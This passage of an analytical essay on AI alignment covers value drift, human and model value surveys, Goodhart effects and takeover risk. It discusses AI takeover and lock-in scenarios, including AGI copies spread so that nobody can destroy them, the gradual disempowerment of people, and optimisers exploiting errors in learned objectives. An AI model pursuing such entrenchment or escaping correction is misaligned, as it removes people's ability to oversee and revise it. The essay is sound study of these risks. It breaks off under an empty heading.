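Psychologists have measured how similar people's values are now. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used surveys from 63 nations in which people rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi sorted 45 of the values into ten types and averaged the ratings for each type. Their data came from 13 representative or nearly representative samples of adults, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54 nations.

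On average, all three groups put benevolence first, meaning qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and loyalty. Next came self-direction and universalism, which includes equality and social justice, and power came last. To see how far individual countries agreed with this order, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ratings with the average of the other samples:

| Samples | Mean correlation with the average of the others |
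|---|---|
| Adults, 13 samples | 0.92 |
| Teachers, 56 nations | 0.90 |
| Students, 54 nations | 0.91 |
| Teachers, African nations only | 0.80 |
| Students, African nations only | 0.73 |

Every black African sample of teachers or students gave the most weight, on average, to conformity, so the common order is not universal. Some of the misfit may come from unreliable answers, because the questionnaire uses abstract ratings that do not suit every population. A correlation with the average also overstates how closely two countries agree. If each country correlates at 0.91 with the average and departs from it independently of the others, two countries correlate at only about 0.83.

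Schwartz and Bardi explain the common order much as Shah would. Every group needs its members to cooperate, to work and solve problems, and to satisfy some of their own desires. Adults therefore teach children values that meet these needs, and cooperation comes first because group life would otherwise break down. Schwartz and Bardi consider this theory plausible but cannot prove it. If it is correct, AI systems might come to value cooperation and work for similar reasons. But they do not grow up in families, and they may have no desires that a group must satisfy to keep them from giving up.

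The study compares countries rather than generations. Its closest approximation to a generational comparison is between the teachers and the younger students, whose average ratings correlate at 0.93. The two groups still differ significantly on eight of the ten value types. For example, teachers care more about security and tradition and less about pleasure. It is hard to know how much of this difference is drift, because many students will probably come to value security more once they have jobs and children.

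People can also say that they value honesty and then cheat. Schwartz and Bardi respond by citing studies from many countries in which people's ratings were related to voting, choice of occupation and other behaviour in the expected ways. Those studies show that the ratings are informative, but not that people with similar ratings want the same outcomes. People in two nations at war may all rate loyalty near the top and give identical answers to every question, while each side hopes the other will lose. Shah's argument depends on how people rank outcomes, and the two sides rank the possible outcomes of the war in opposite ways.

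Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, chose about 1,200 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B) play them. Each persona had biographical details, a communication style and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The models then held about 4,000 conversations in character on topics such as the retirement age and limits on farmers' water use. After each conversation, the persona kept a summary that could influence what it said later.

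More than half of the personas did not express their assigned values even at the start, and only 2–7% drifted after repeated conversations. Personas with moderate values tended to move towards tradition and survival, and some combinations of values that are rare among real people became much too common. Removing the demographic details made some models match the assigned values more closely but did not fix the general problem.

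These results count somewhat against Barnett's argument from training data. The models had learned from a great deal of human writing and had explicit instructions about which values to express, but they often expressed others. However, the experiment measures how well a model plays a part, and a model that does this badly may still have decent values of its own. The low rate of drift is not very reassuring, since a persona can express the wrong values consistently.

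Atif and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models' answers to survey questions leaned towards Western, educated and liberal views, even when the models were told to answer as somebody else. Those are at least human views, as Barnett would expect, but the lean suggests that the models' answers match some people's views much more closely than others'. So a Danish professor may have more reason than a Ugandan farmer to be reassured that models are trained on human data.

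All these measurements come from people and models with little power. Most people who rate benevolence above power could help or harm only a few others, and nobody has seen what they would do with control of a galaxy. The models' answers could not change anything outside the experiment. Two groups that agree under these conditions may still disagree about outcomes that neither could yet bring about.

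## How correlation and power set the stakes

Two people's values can be similar in at least three ways. Their values overlap if both care about some of the same things, such as happiness. They agree in everyday life if they make the same choices about schools, taxes and neighbours. Their values correlate if they would give similar scores to all possible outcomes, including ones that neither could bring about.

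Suppose Anna and Ben both care about happiness and knowledge and about nothing else, so that their values overlap completely. They score six outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A school opens | 2 | 2 |
| A hospital opens | 1 | 1 |
| The hospital burns down | −1 | −1 |
| The school burns down | −2 | −2 |
| A galaxy full of blissful beings who never learn anything | 10 | 1 |
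| A galaxy full of unconscious machines that discover everything | 1 | 10 |

Anna and Ben would make the same choice between any two of the first four outcomes. But their scores over all six have a correlation of only about 0.1, because each longs for a galaxy that the other hardly cares about.

The correlation depends on which outcomes one includes. While Anna and Ben sit on a town council, only the first four rows matter and ρ is 1. If one of them gains control of a galaxy, the last two rows also matter and ρ falls to 0.1. So power both lets people get more of what they want and gives them choices they disagree about.

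The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on the other side of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all oppose stealing from the poor, but they would want very different things done with the universe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this comparison in his essay *An even deeper atheism*.

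### Choosing the best of N worlds

A simple model shows how correlation and power combine. The new holders of power can bring about any one of N possible worlds, and they choose the one that scores highest by their own values. Your scores and theirs both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. This means that your score for a world equals ρ times their score plus a part that has nothing to do with theirs. When they choose the world they like best, the unrelated part is still zero on average, so:

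your expected score = ρ × m(N)

Here m(N) is the expected highest score among N worlds, which is also what you would get if you made the choice yourself.

| Number of worlds (N) | You choose | They choose, ρ = 0.9 | They choose, ρ = 0.5 | They choose, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.37 | 2.43 | 0 |

You keep a fraction ρ of the best possible score, however much power the new holders have. But the absolute shortfall grows with power: with ρ = 0.5, it rises from 0.77 with ten worlds to 2.43 with a million.

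In this model, you benefit when people who partly agree with you become more powerful. If someone's values correlate with yours at 0.5 and they choose from a million worlds, your expected score is 2.43, compared with 1.54 if you chose from ten worlds yourself. If the correlation is negative, your expected score falls as they become more powerful. At ρ = −0.5, it is −0.77 when they choose from ten worlds and −2.43 when they choose from a million.

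If ρ is zero, you should expect an average world, and how bad that is depends on what the N worlds are. If they are different ways to run a prosperous country, the average one may be quite pleasant. If they are random arrangements of matter, the average one almost certainly contains nobody. People who think uncorrelated values would be a catastrophe usually have something like the random arrangements in mind, but the holders of power might be choosing from a much better list.

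### Heavy-tailed errors

The fraction you keep stays at ρ only because the scores are normally distributed. If you rank a million people by the sum of their marks in two exams, the person who comes first probably did very well in both. If you rank them instead by their height in centimetres plus their wealth in thousands of pounds, the person who comes first is extremely rich and probably of ordinary height, because the tallest person is less than twice as tall as the average but the richest may be thousands of times as rich.

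Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are as common as they are for wealth, and light-tailed if they are as rare as they are for height. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how heavy tails affect AI systems that people train on an imperfect measure of what they want. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Let V be your score for an outcome and let X be the error, so that the holders of power choose by V + X. Kwa and colleagues proved that as the holders accept only outcomes with higher and higher totals, the expected value of V falls back to its ordinary average if:

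- V and X are independent and V has a finite average;
- X is subexponential, which means that the chance that two independent draws add up to more than x approaches twice the chance that a single draw exceeds x, as x grows;
- extreme values of V are much rarer than extreme values of X, so that t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p greater than 1.

In that case, the effort spent on choosing gains nothing. They also proved a much more encouraging result for light tails. If V and X are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero, then the expected value of V grows without limit.

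You can't work out how much you will lose from the correlation alone. Suppose V is normal and X has the same variance as V. The correlation between V and V + X is about 0.71 whether the tail of X is light or heavy. If X is normal too, you keep 71% of the best possible score at any level of power. If X is heavy-tailed enough, the fraction you keep falls towards zero as the number of worlds grows.

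The independence condition matters as well. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error X is always zero on average and never heavy-tailed, but varies only when the true value V is between −1 and 1. A very high total then nearly always comes from a large error, so selecting for very high totals favours outcomes you consider unremarkable. In practice, errors and true values are probably seldom independent. For example, a society that overrates military glory will make its largest errors about wars, which are also among the worst outcomes.

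Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy tails occur in practice, using two open models that score text for AI training. They examined the scores for 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. Most of the results were consistent with light tails, though one was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but earlier research had found that optimizing hard for such scores can lower the text's true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the scoring errors in that research were not independent of quality. Nobody has measured human values in a similar way, but someone who believes that one act of worship outweighs any amount of earthly suffering presumably has very heavy-tailed scores.

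### Valued features that the new holders ignore

Things can also go badly if the new holders are indifferent to something you value. Suppose our descendants love art and science but do not care about wild animals. As long as clearing forests is expensive, many will survive. If clearing them becomes cheap and the land can hold concert halls, the animals will probably disappear even though nobody dislikes them.

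*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this idea into a theorem. In its model, a person values L features of the world and gives a machine an objective that mentions fewer than L of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited, so eventually the machine can raise some features only by lowering others.

Their example is a website that recommends posts to its users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. The site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when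 all four features stand at 5, so the designers would be pleased with the system for the first half of the process. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the total is only 14.1.

In this example the loss is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be as large as you like if some ignored feature can fall far enough and if, for any level of welfare, the set of possible worlds at least that good is compact. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Apart from some technical requirements, it is enough that each feature adds less and less welfare per unit of resources as you get more of it.

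The theorem therefore applies only when the new holders give no weight at all to something and keep optimising until they have used up the available trade-offs. Someone who cares a little about wild animals might keep some forests, at least if each forest mattered more to her as fewer remained. The loss also disappears if the machine cannot change the features its objective leaves out, because any gain by its own standard is then a real gain. Correcting the objective along the way can help too, which is one reason control matters.

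### Is value fragile?

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a much more sweeping conclusion in *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality shape it. He gave three examples of minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind that does not get bored finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time.
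- A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either.
- A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky thought that more than one of these omissions would be fatal, though he did not think all of them would be. He did not object to a galaxy full of strange creatures with pleasures he could not understand, and wrote that this is how the future looks if things go right. But he thought people who expected such a galaxy to appear by itself had forgotten that their enthusiasm for strange creatures is a human value too. If nothing in the universe has that value, nothing will work to make the universe varied and interesting. For example, human boredom includes a wish for novelty for its own sake,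 whereas a mind that wanted only to maximise something would explore just enough to find a good option and then stay with it.

All three examples remove a value completely, but small errors need not do that. Suppose the new holders maximise U + W, where U is your score and W is some foreign value that always lies between 0 and 1. However powerful they are, the world they choose is at most one point worse than the best world by your standard, because W can never make up for losing more than one point of U. If one point is a small loss, you will hardly mind. *On the fragility of values*, a post on LessWrong, argued on these grounds that values are fairly robust once someone has fully spelled them out, and fragile mainly while someone is still trying to define them.

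Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, had doubts about the defining stage too. In *But exactly how complex and fragile* she compared writing down human values with describing a face. Someone describing a face by hand might forget to mention nostrils, the kind of mistake in Yudkowsky's examples. A machine that learns from many pictures of faces also makes mistakes, but most of what it produces looks very much like a face. She guessed that machines could learn human values in the same way, without losing nearly everything. She also thought a hundred people who spent a hundred years on a written description might get fairly close.

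A commenter replied that anything that tries to maximise a learned score will look for errors in it. The objection is a good one, because a machine can draw convincing typical faces and still give its highest score to a picture that no person would recognise as a face. Whether it succeeds depends, as before, on how large the errors become in extreme cases and whether anyone pushes the score that far.

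Grace also questioned the usual assumption that one system takes over the world suddenly and keeps its values for ever. The world already contains corporations, political movements and some odd individuals whose aims differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure keep them partly in check. She thought that if AI systems gained influence gradually, it would matter how quickly they pushed the world off course compared with how quickly people could push back. A later reviewer of her post made the related point that fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so it is hard to say whether value is fragile without saying what changes, by how much, and in what kind of world.

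### Other people's hearts

If small differences in values are fatal whenever someone optimises hard enough, it is not obvious why only AI systems should worry us. Carlsmith explores this question in *An even deeper atheism*. As he reconstructs the argument for fragility, two sets of values may correlate among familiar outcomes but stop correlating when someone searches a far larger range. This argument is not specific to machines. People share bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has yet shown that this is enough to make the argument fail for them.

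His more uncomfortable examples include several friends who would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life inside a machine that supplies perfect illusions. Their ideal futures would be almost worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and agree about most practical questions, but given unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Selfish people disagree even if their values have exactly the same form, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

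Taken to its limit, this reasoning means that you can trust nobody but yourself with the future, and not even yourself after you have read a moving book or fallen in love. This lack of faith in anyone's values except one's own current ones is the deeper atheism of the title. Carlsmith does not hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks that a great many humans would produce futures far better than a universe of paperclips. But he points out that people who rely on the argument for fragility need a further reason to stop short of this limit. They might say that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

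Carlsmith's extension can be an argument against extreme fragility. Most people are confident that their neighbour's ideal future would be worth something to them. If they are right, some imperfect correlations between values survive a lot of optimisation, and the correlation between our values and those of some AI systems may survive it too. Barnett had reasoned similarly when he told Shah that, if utilitarianism is fragile, future humans may also lose it.

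Shah's own answer was that "cosmopolitan utilitarian-ish values aren't fragile", which was partly why he thought genetic engineering and uploading would be broadly fine. This is plausible if it means that such values tolerate small changes in the people who hold power. Someone who wants all kinds of beings to flourish in their own way will rate many different futures highly, including ones whose inhabitants have unfamiliar tastes. It doesn't follow that a fresh draw of values would probably be cosmopolitan. Yudkowsky could accept that a cosmopolitan would be happy with many futures and still expect most possible minds to produce none of them.

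### What changes when nobody has all the power

In the best-of-N model the new holders choose the whole world. If they control only part of it, the people who disagree with them can use the rest. Suppose you keep a share s of all resources, the holders of the remaining resources have values that correlate with yours at ρ, and the value of the world is the sum of the values of its parts. Measured from an average world, the fraction of the best possible score that you can expect is:

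s + (1 − s)ρ

If Ben controls everything, Anna can expect only about a tenth of what she would get by choosing herself, because ρ is about 0.1. If she keeps a fifth of the galaxies, she can expect 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 28%. If Ben's errors are so heavy-tailed that his galaxies are no better than average to her, she still gets 20% from her own share. That 20% does not depend on Ben's values, but her total would be lower if he filled his galaxies with things she hates.

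Trade can raise this further, as it does for Forethought's collector of Roman coins. One forum participant imagined a version of himself who had grown up loving spiders instead of small fluffy animals. He thought the two would get along and could agree to put rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another. A single ruler with fixed tastes would have no reason to make such a deal.

Bargains do not always favour the people who care most about large quantities. If Alice wants to fill galaxies with happy people and Bob would be content with a few planets, Alice might hope to get nearly everything else. But if they start with equal power, Bob may demand half of it, since he knows how much she wants the rest. People can also extract concessions by threatening to create things that others hate. And a division of power protects a minority only while nobody can take its share away. One forum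 participant thought it more likely that a single agent would take control, or that the powerful agents would all come to want the same thing, than that agents with different aims would compromise. The person he was debating did not think control by a single agent was so likely, because a team would build any advanced AI and its members would be under pressure to compromise with one another.

### The value of trying

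Ryan Greenblatt, who made the first objection to Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, thought that a small share held by people who set out to create valuable lives could matter more than everything else combined. He argued that they could create far more value with the same amount of computation than would ever arise as a side effect of economic activity.

Another participant roughly estimated that, by a total utilitarian's standards, a civilisation that used all of a star's energy to produce good experiences would be at least 10^15 times as good as one with ten billion happy people around the same star. If that is right, and people devoted one star in a million to such experiences, those stars would still contain about a billion times as much value as all the others.

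Greenblatt also expected altruists to end up with more than their initial share of resources. Suppose 10% of resources belong to people who want to do as much good as possible, and 90% to people who compete for status. The status-seekers may want the finest land on Earth or the prettiest stars, which use up little computing power, so the altruists could buy most of the computation cheaply.

Barnett did not see why altruistic spending should count for so much more than selfish spending. He argued that a utilitarian should value an intensely happy experience equally whether an AI system creates it for itself or for someone else. He added that humans are few, so a future that makes them all extremely rich might contain less happiness than one with a much larger population of poorer AI systems. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings who do not care to create others are a very inefficient source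 of value, and that both of Barnett's populations would be negligible compared with what people could create on purpose.

If one accepts the total utilitarian measure, Greenblatt's argument seems right about where most of the value would be, but it does not establish that humans would create more of that value than AI systems would. For that, he relied on the expectation that humans who think carefully about morality will tend to converge on something like his own views, and that AI systems will do so much less. The agreement would also have to be close. He guessed that two agents who both tried to maximise good experiences could differ so much about which experiences are best that each would find the other's work a hundred times less valuable per unit of computation. His argument therefore makes it more important who the deliberate optimisers are, and less important what everybody else wants.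 It matters little to someone who mainly cares about people alive today, because those people could all have splendid lives with a tiny fraction of the available resources.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many futures would come close to the best one achievable. They separate Surviving, the probability that we avoid a future of near-zero value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do. Their case for working on Flourishing relies on the idea that we are already closer to the maximum on Surviving. Suppose, for illustration, that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the best achievable value. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best. Raising Surviving to 100% would increase that only to 10%, while raising Flourishing to 50% would increase it to 40%.

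Moorhouse and MacAskill think that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, unless people make serious and coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes. They reject the view they call "easy eutopia", on which near-best futures are a large target that society would reach in many ways without aiming carefully. Their position fits Greenblatt's picture, in which most of the value comes from people who aim for it.

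A target can be narrow without being hard to hit. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers were trying to build them. Our chance of hitting a narrow target depends on whether anyone with enough power, and with values close enough to one's own, will be aiming at it.

Missing the target need not be terrible either. Someone in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* observed that our own world with all its pain removed might be worth no more than a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible future, though a future worth that little sounds barren. A future that far below the best could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than there has ever been.

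## What control over the process adds

Control over the process lets people influence which values will hold power, while correlation and shared background only help them predict it. For example, a school that wants good teachers can train the ones it has and dismiss those who turn out badly, rather than just hope that good ones apply.

Shah appealed to control when he ranked human-level aliens as more worrying than human-level AI. Engineers decide what an AI system learns from, and they can test it, retrain it or switch it off. Aliens who walk out of a portal have already grown up somewhere else, so unless people can close the portal, they can only bargain with the aliens and try to persuade them. Shah also appealed to control when he suggested that deliberate choice of values might soon reduce drift between generations, and he thought an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress once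 AI systems improve AI) would make that choice easier.

### Three reasons to want control

Control can keep new values close to old ones. Parents who choose a religious school for their daughter are trying to do this, and a society that could design its successors might do it almost perfectly. But control serves only the people who have it. If Shah's imagined lovers of war set the values, they would fix their own in place more firmly than culture could. His hope about setting values deliberately therefore depends on who sets them and how far their values correlate with his.

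Control also allows people to correct mistakes. Let r be the fraction of lost influence that people later restore to its old values. The retention that lasts is then:

lasting retention = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)

Suppose a change causes 40% of influence to lose its present values, and people then reverse three quarters of that loss. The lasting loss is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, the same as if 90% of influence had kept its values and nobody had corrected anything.

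The two routes to 10% can still differ in important ways. While new holders have 40% of influence, they may start a war or cut down a forest, and no later correction will undo that. But people who correct changes can choose which ones to reverse. Suppose they come to welcome a quarter of the changes and regret the rest. If they reverse only the changes they regret, they will welcome all of the 10% that stays changed. With a retention of 0.9, the same mix of changes and no correction, they would regret three quarters of the 10%.

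Correction also requires that the people who mind the loss have enough power to reverse it. Those whose values have changed will rarely see the change as a mistake. The 60% who kept their values could outvote the other 40%, but if only 40% had kept them, that minority might lose the vote and then the rest of its influence.

Finally, people may have a claim to decide their own future whatever the result. A thirty-year-old woman can object to her parents choosing her husband even if they would choose better than she would. On this view, rulers who took power without consent would wrong the people they rule, even if the rulers' values correlated perfectly with everyone else's. A total utilitarian would deny this and treat control only as a means to good results. But anyone who accepts the claim has to extend it to future people, which limits what the present generation may do to keep future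 people's values close to its own.

### Has any generation chosen its future?

Garfinkel argued that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never had control of its future. He was objecting to the claim, often made by people who worry about AI, that humanity could lose that control. Ten thousand years ago, nobody decided that farming would gradually replace hunting and gathering, or that states would grow, slavery would become common, disease would spread, or divisions between classes and between men and women would harden. People did not choose the modern world either, and hardly anyone understood the change while it was happening. Garfinkel allowed that some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. But he thought that no generation really gets to choose its future while competition is strong or values drift largely at random.

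He offered three sharper versions of the concern:

- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity might have a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating and then locking some things in, and might miss it.

Control over the long-run future, control over one's own life and satisfaction don't always go together. Garfinkel suggested that the people in *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep humans in a simulated world, may have nearly as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers had 20,000 years ago, although they have far less control over their own lives. And if rulers could design their subjects to be content, nobody would be dissatisfied, however little say the subjects had.

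None of the three requires AI systems to disobey anyone. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons. Garfinkel pointed out that its failure had much more to do with politics than with the design of the bombs. A similar failure could occur with AI that does roughly what its users intend.

He added in a note that missing a chance to take control is bad only if the generation that had the chance would have chosen a better future than the default path. If the Romans had been able to control the future, they might have made slavery permanent, and most people today would be glad that they couldn't.

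One commenter replied that AI could take away humanity's *potential* to control its future, which humanity can have without ever having used it. A child has little control over her life, but someone who prevents her from growing up still takes away her chance to gain it. Another participant made the stronger claim that AI will take control one way or the other, so shaping that transition is our first and last opportunity to take control. The participant conceded that this is less likely than the weaker claim that AI is one opportunity among several. But it would matter so much if true that people might reasonably base most of their work on it.

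The commenter's reply justifies the phrase "losing control", but Garfinkel's note also applies to potential. Unless people have a claim to control for its own sake, potential is worth only as much as what they would do with it.

Garfinkel's history isn't a reason to relax, either. He accepted that AI could lead to something much worse by our values than farming was by the values of hunter-gatherers, but he treated this as a separate question from whether we will have less freedom to choose. Carlsmith similarly replied to Hanson that a large drift in values without AI would call for more control. One participant in Garfinkel's discussion also expected values to shape long-run change more than they have so far, because people will be able to reshape their surroundings at will.

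### How competition selects values

Competition can change which values hold power without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a country has two kinds of family. The savers reinvest all they can, and their wealth grows by 3% a year, while the musicians spend part of their income on concerts, and their wealth grows by 2%. If the savers start with 1% of all wealth, they have half of it after about 470 years and 99% after about 940. The musicians end up with almost no influence even if every child grows up with exactly its parents' values.

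The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored where this might lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds replace more and more of their mental functions with efficient standard modules, because those that do outcompete the others. The eventual result is a complex, productive economy in which nobody is conscious. In another, agents who do nothing but work displace those who also spend time on play, humour and art. These pastimes may have helped our ancestors partly by displaying their health and intelligence, but an employer who could inspect a digital mind directly would not need such displays.

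Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits are advantageous, for example by taxing savers to support musicians. This would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

His scenarios rely on untested claims, such as that unconscious modules could do everything conscious minds do, or that joyless workers produce more than cheerful ones. Selection also takes centuries at a difference of one percentage point a year, and governments may rewrite the tax laws many times in that period. Digital minds that copied themselves every day could make selection much faster.

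A more general objection is that agents with foresight can postpone pursuing what they value. The musicians could live exactly like the savers for a thousand years and hold all their concerts afterwards. If agents with any values can follow the most competitive strategy, competition no longer favours some values over others. Writers on AI call this the decoupling of values and competition, and many expect it to happen.

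One forum participant thought there was at least a 30% chance that decoupling will not happen. Postponement works only if agents can ensure, without giving anything up, that their successors will share their values, and the musicians' great-grandchildren may have forgotten what the money was for. Agents who are happy for almost any successor to hold power can skip checking their successors' values and experiment more boldly. If checking slows growth by one percentage point a year, careful agents will fall behind as fast as the musicians did. The participant cited countries whose colonies eventually broke away. Some of those colonies became extremely influential and preserved much of the parent country's influence.

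The usual answer is that AI systems will be able to copy their goals exactly and inspect one another's minds. The participant replied that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members think. That is weak evidence, because controlling societies may be held back by corruption or bad information rather than by keeping values stable. A better reply was that AI systems will be able to alter their own design far more than people can, so they will have more to check.

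If values and competition stay linked, it becomes harder for anyone to keep human values dominant for long. But a system that cares only about paperclips also becomes less likely to win. The participant guessed that a future controlled by AI systems that had evolved this way would be about a tenth as good as one in which humans kept control, which is still far better than a future of paperclips.

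### Institutions that no longer need people

Similar pressures act on institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. The argument relies on the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A king who depends on taxes from farmers has to leave them enough seed to plant, whereas a ruler who depends on oil revenue can neglect almost everyone.

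If AI systems come to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, a company that keeps human managers will lose business to one that does not. A state could fund itself by taxing machines, and machines could write most of the books and songs. Everyone might get what they asked for from their own AI system while people as a group lost the ability to change course. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. Because human flourishing takes a lot of resources, they think the process could end in extinction.

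Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this picture reinforces the harm, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict and organised resistance instead. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but that people decide whether to walk through it. Their decision depends on what they believe. For example, if enough customers think that a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

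Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but not to doubt that it would happen. Strikes and tax revolts work because somebody needs the labour or the money, and on Kulveit and colleagues' account that need disappears. So the resistance he expects would have to come early, while governments and firms still depend on the people resisting.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned systems might handle difficult problems better and so increase our effective control. The essay also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge, and estimates that such scenarios are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

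Whether handing over power would be good depends on why people want control. If they only want the world's values to stay close to their own, they lose nothing by giving power to systems that reliably share their values. If they want to be able to correct mistakes, it matters whether they could take the power back. And if they have a claim to decide for themselves, even a wise and faithful steward might violate it, unless they had freely chosen the steward and could dismiss it.

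Reliability is also hard to maintain. Another participant in the debate pointed out that an AI system that does what its owner wants might still offer to build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner with impatient rivals could well accept, and the risk would then compound with each successor, just as small losses of retention compound over generations.

### When control is the danger

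Bostrom's remedy for competition was a singleton, which many people would find more frightening than the competition. C. S. Lewis explained why in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), a set of lectures on education and morality. He argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others, including earlier generations over later ones. Normally each generation shapes its successors but also undoes some of what its predecessors wanted. If one generation learned, through eugenics and scientific education, to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be weaker, because they would want only what the planners had decided they should want. Most of that generation would be powerless too, since a small minority would do the planning.

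Lewis also thought that once the planners treated morality as one more thing to manufacture, they would have only their own impulses to guide them in deciding what people should be like. This part of his argument depends on his belief in an objective moral law, and readers who don't share that belief can reply that planners might still care about their descendants. His point about power doesn't depend on it, because even kind planners who made a mistake would build it into people who could no longer recognize it as a mistake.

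Lewis was objecting to a degree of control that parents don't have. Parents have always shaped their children without asking them, but they can't reliably pass on their own values. Many children of strict believers leave the faith, and many children of atheists become religious.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, describes how people could lose this safeguard. It quotes a definition of global value lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under their definition, lock-in happens at a certain time if, before then, powerful actors might end up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. These values may be good or bad, and they may include rules for their own revision.

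MacAskill thinks that values have kept changing partly because people die and cannot determine precisely what the next generation will want. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove both limits. He describes how a dominant world power might make a constitution permanent:

1. It gives an AGI the goal of enforcing the constitution.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution.
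3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions still interpret the constitution in the same way, as if the United States could call up the ghosts of its founders.

Rulers might also live forever, or make copies of themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

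A lock-in of this kind need not look like tyranny. MacAskill thinks the population of a future dictatorship would more likely endorse its leader, because somebody had designed it to do so, than secretly hate the regime, as people usually imagine. The leader would then not need to spy on anyone. The same loss could occur without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances in the same way, parents who design children to share their convictions could halt moral progress without intending to.

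The leaders would not need permanent power at the start. A world government that could hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. This possibility also gives decent people a motive for lock-in, since liberals who leave the future open accept some risk that fascists will take it over.

MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. One objection is that no regime has ever lasted. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. A reader commenting on an article in Forethought's newsletter asked whether several immortal powers with conflicting values would keep fighting, so that natural selection continued among them. This doubt is reasonable and resembles the case against decoupling. MacAskill's essay partly answers it. If defence becomes much easier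 than attack, for instance because nobody can conquer a well-defended star system, rivals could keep their first holdings indefinitely. It is unknown whether advanced technology would favour defence.

### Power to choose and power to revise

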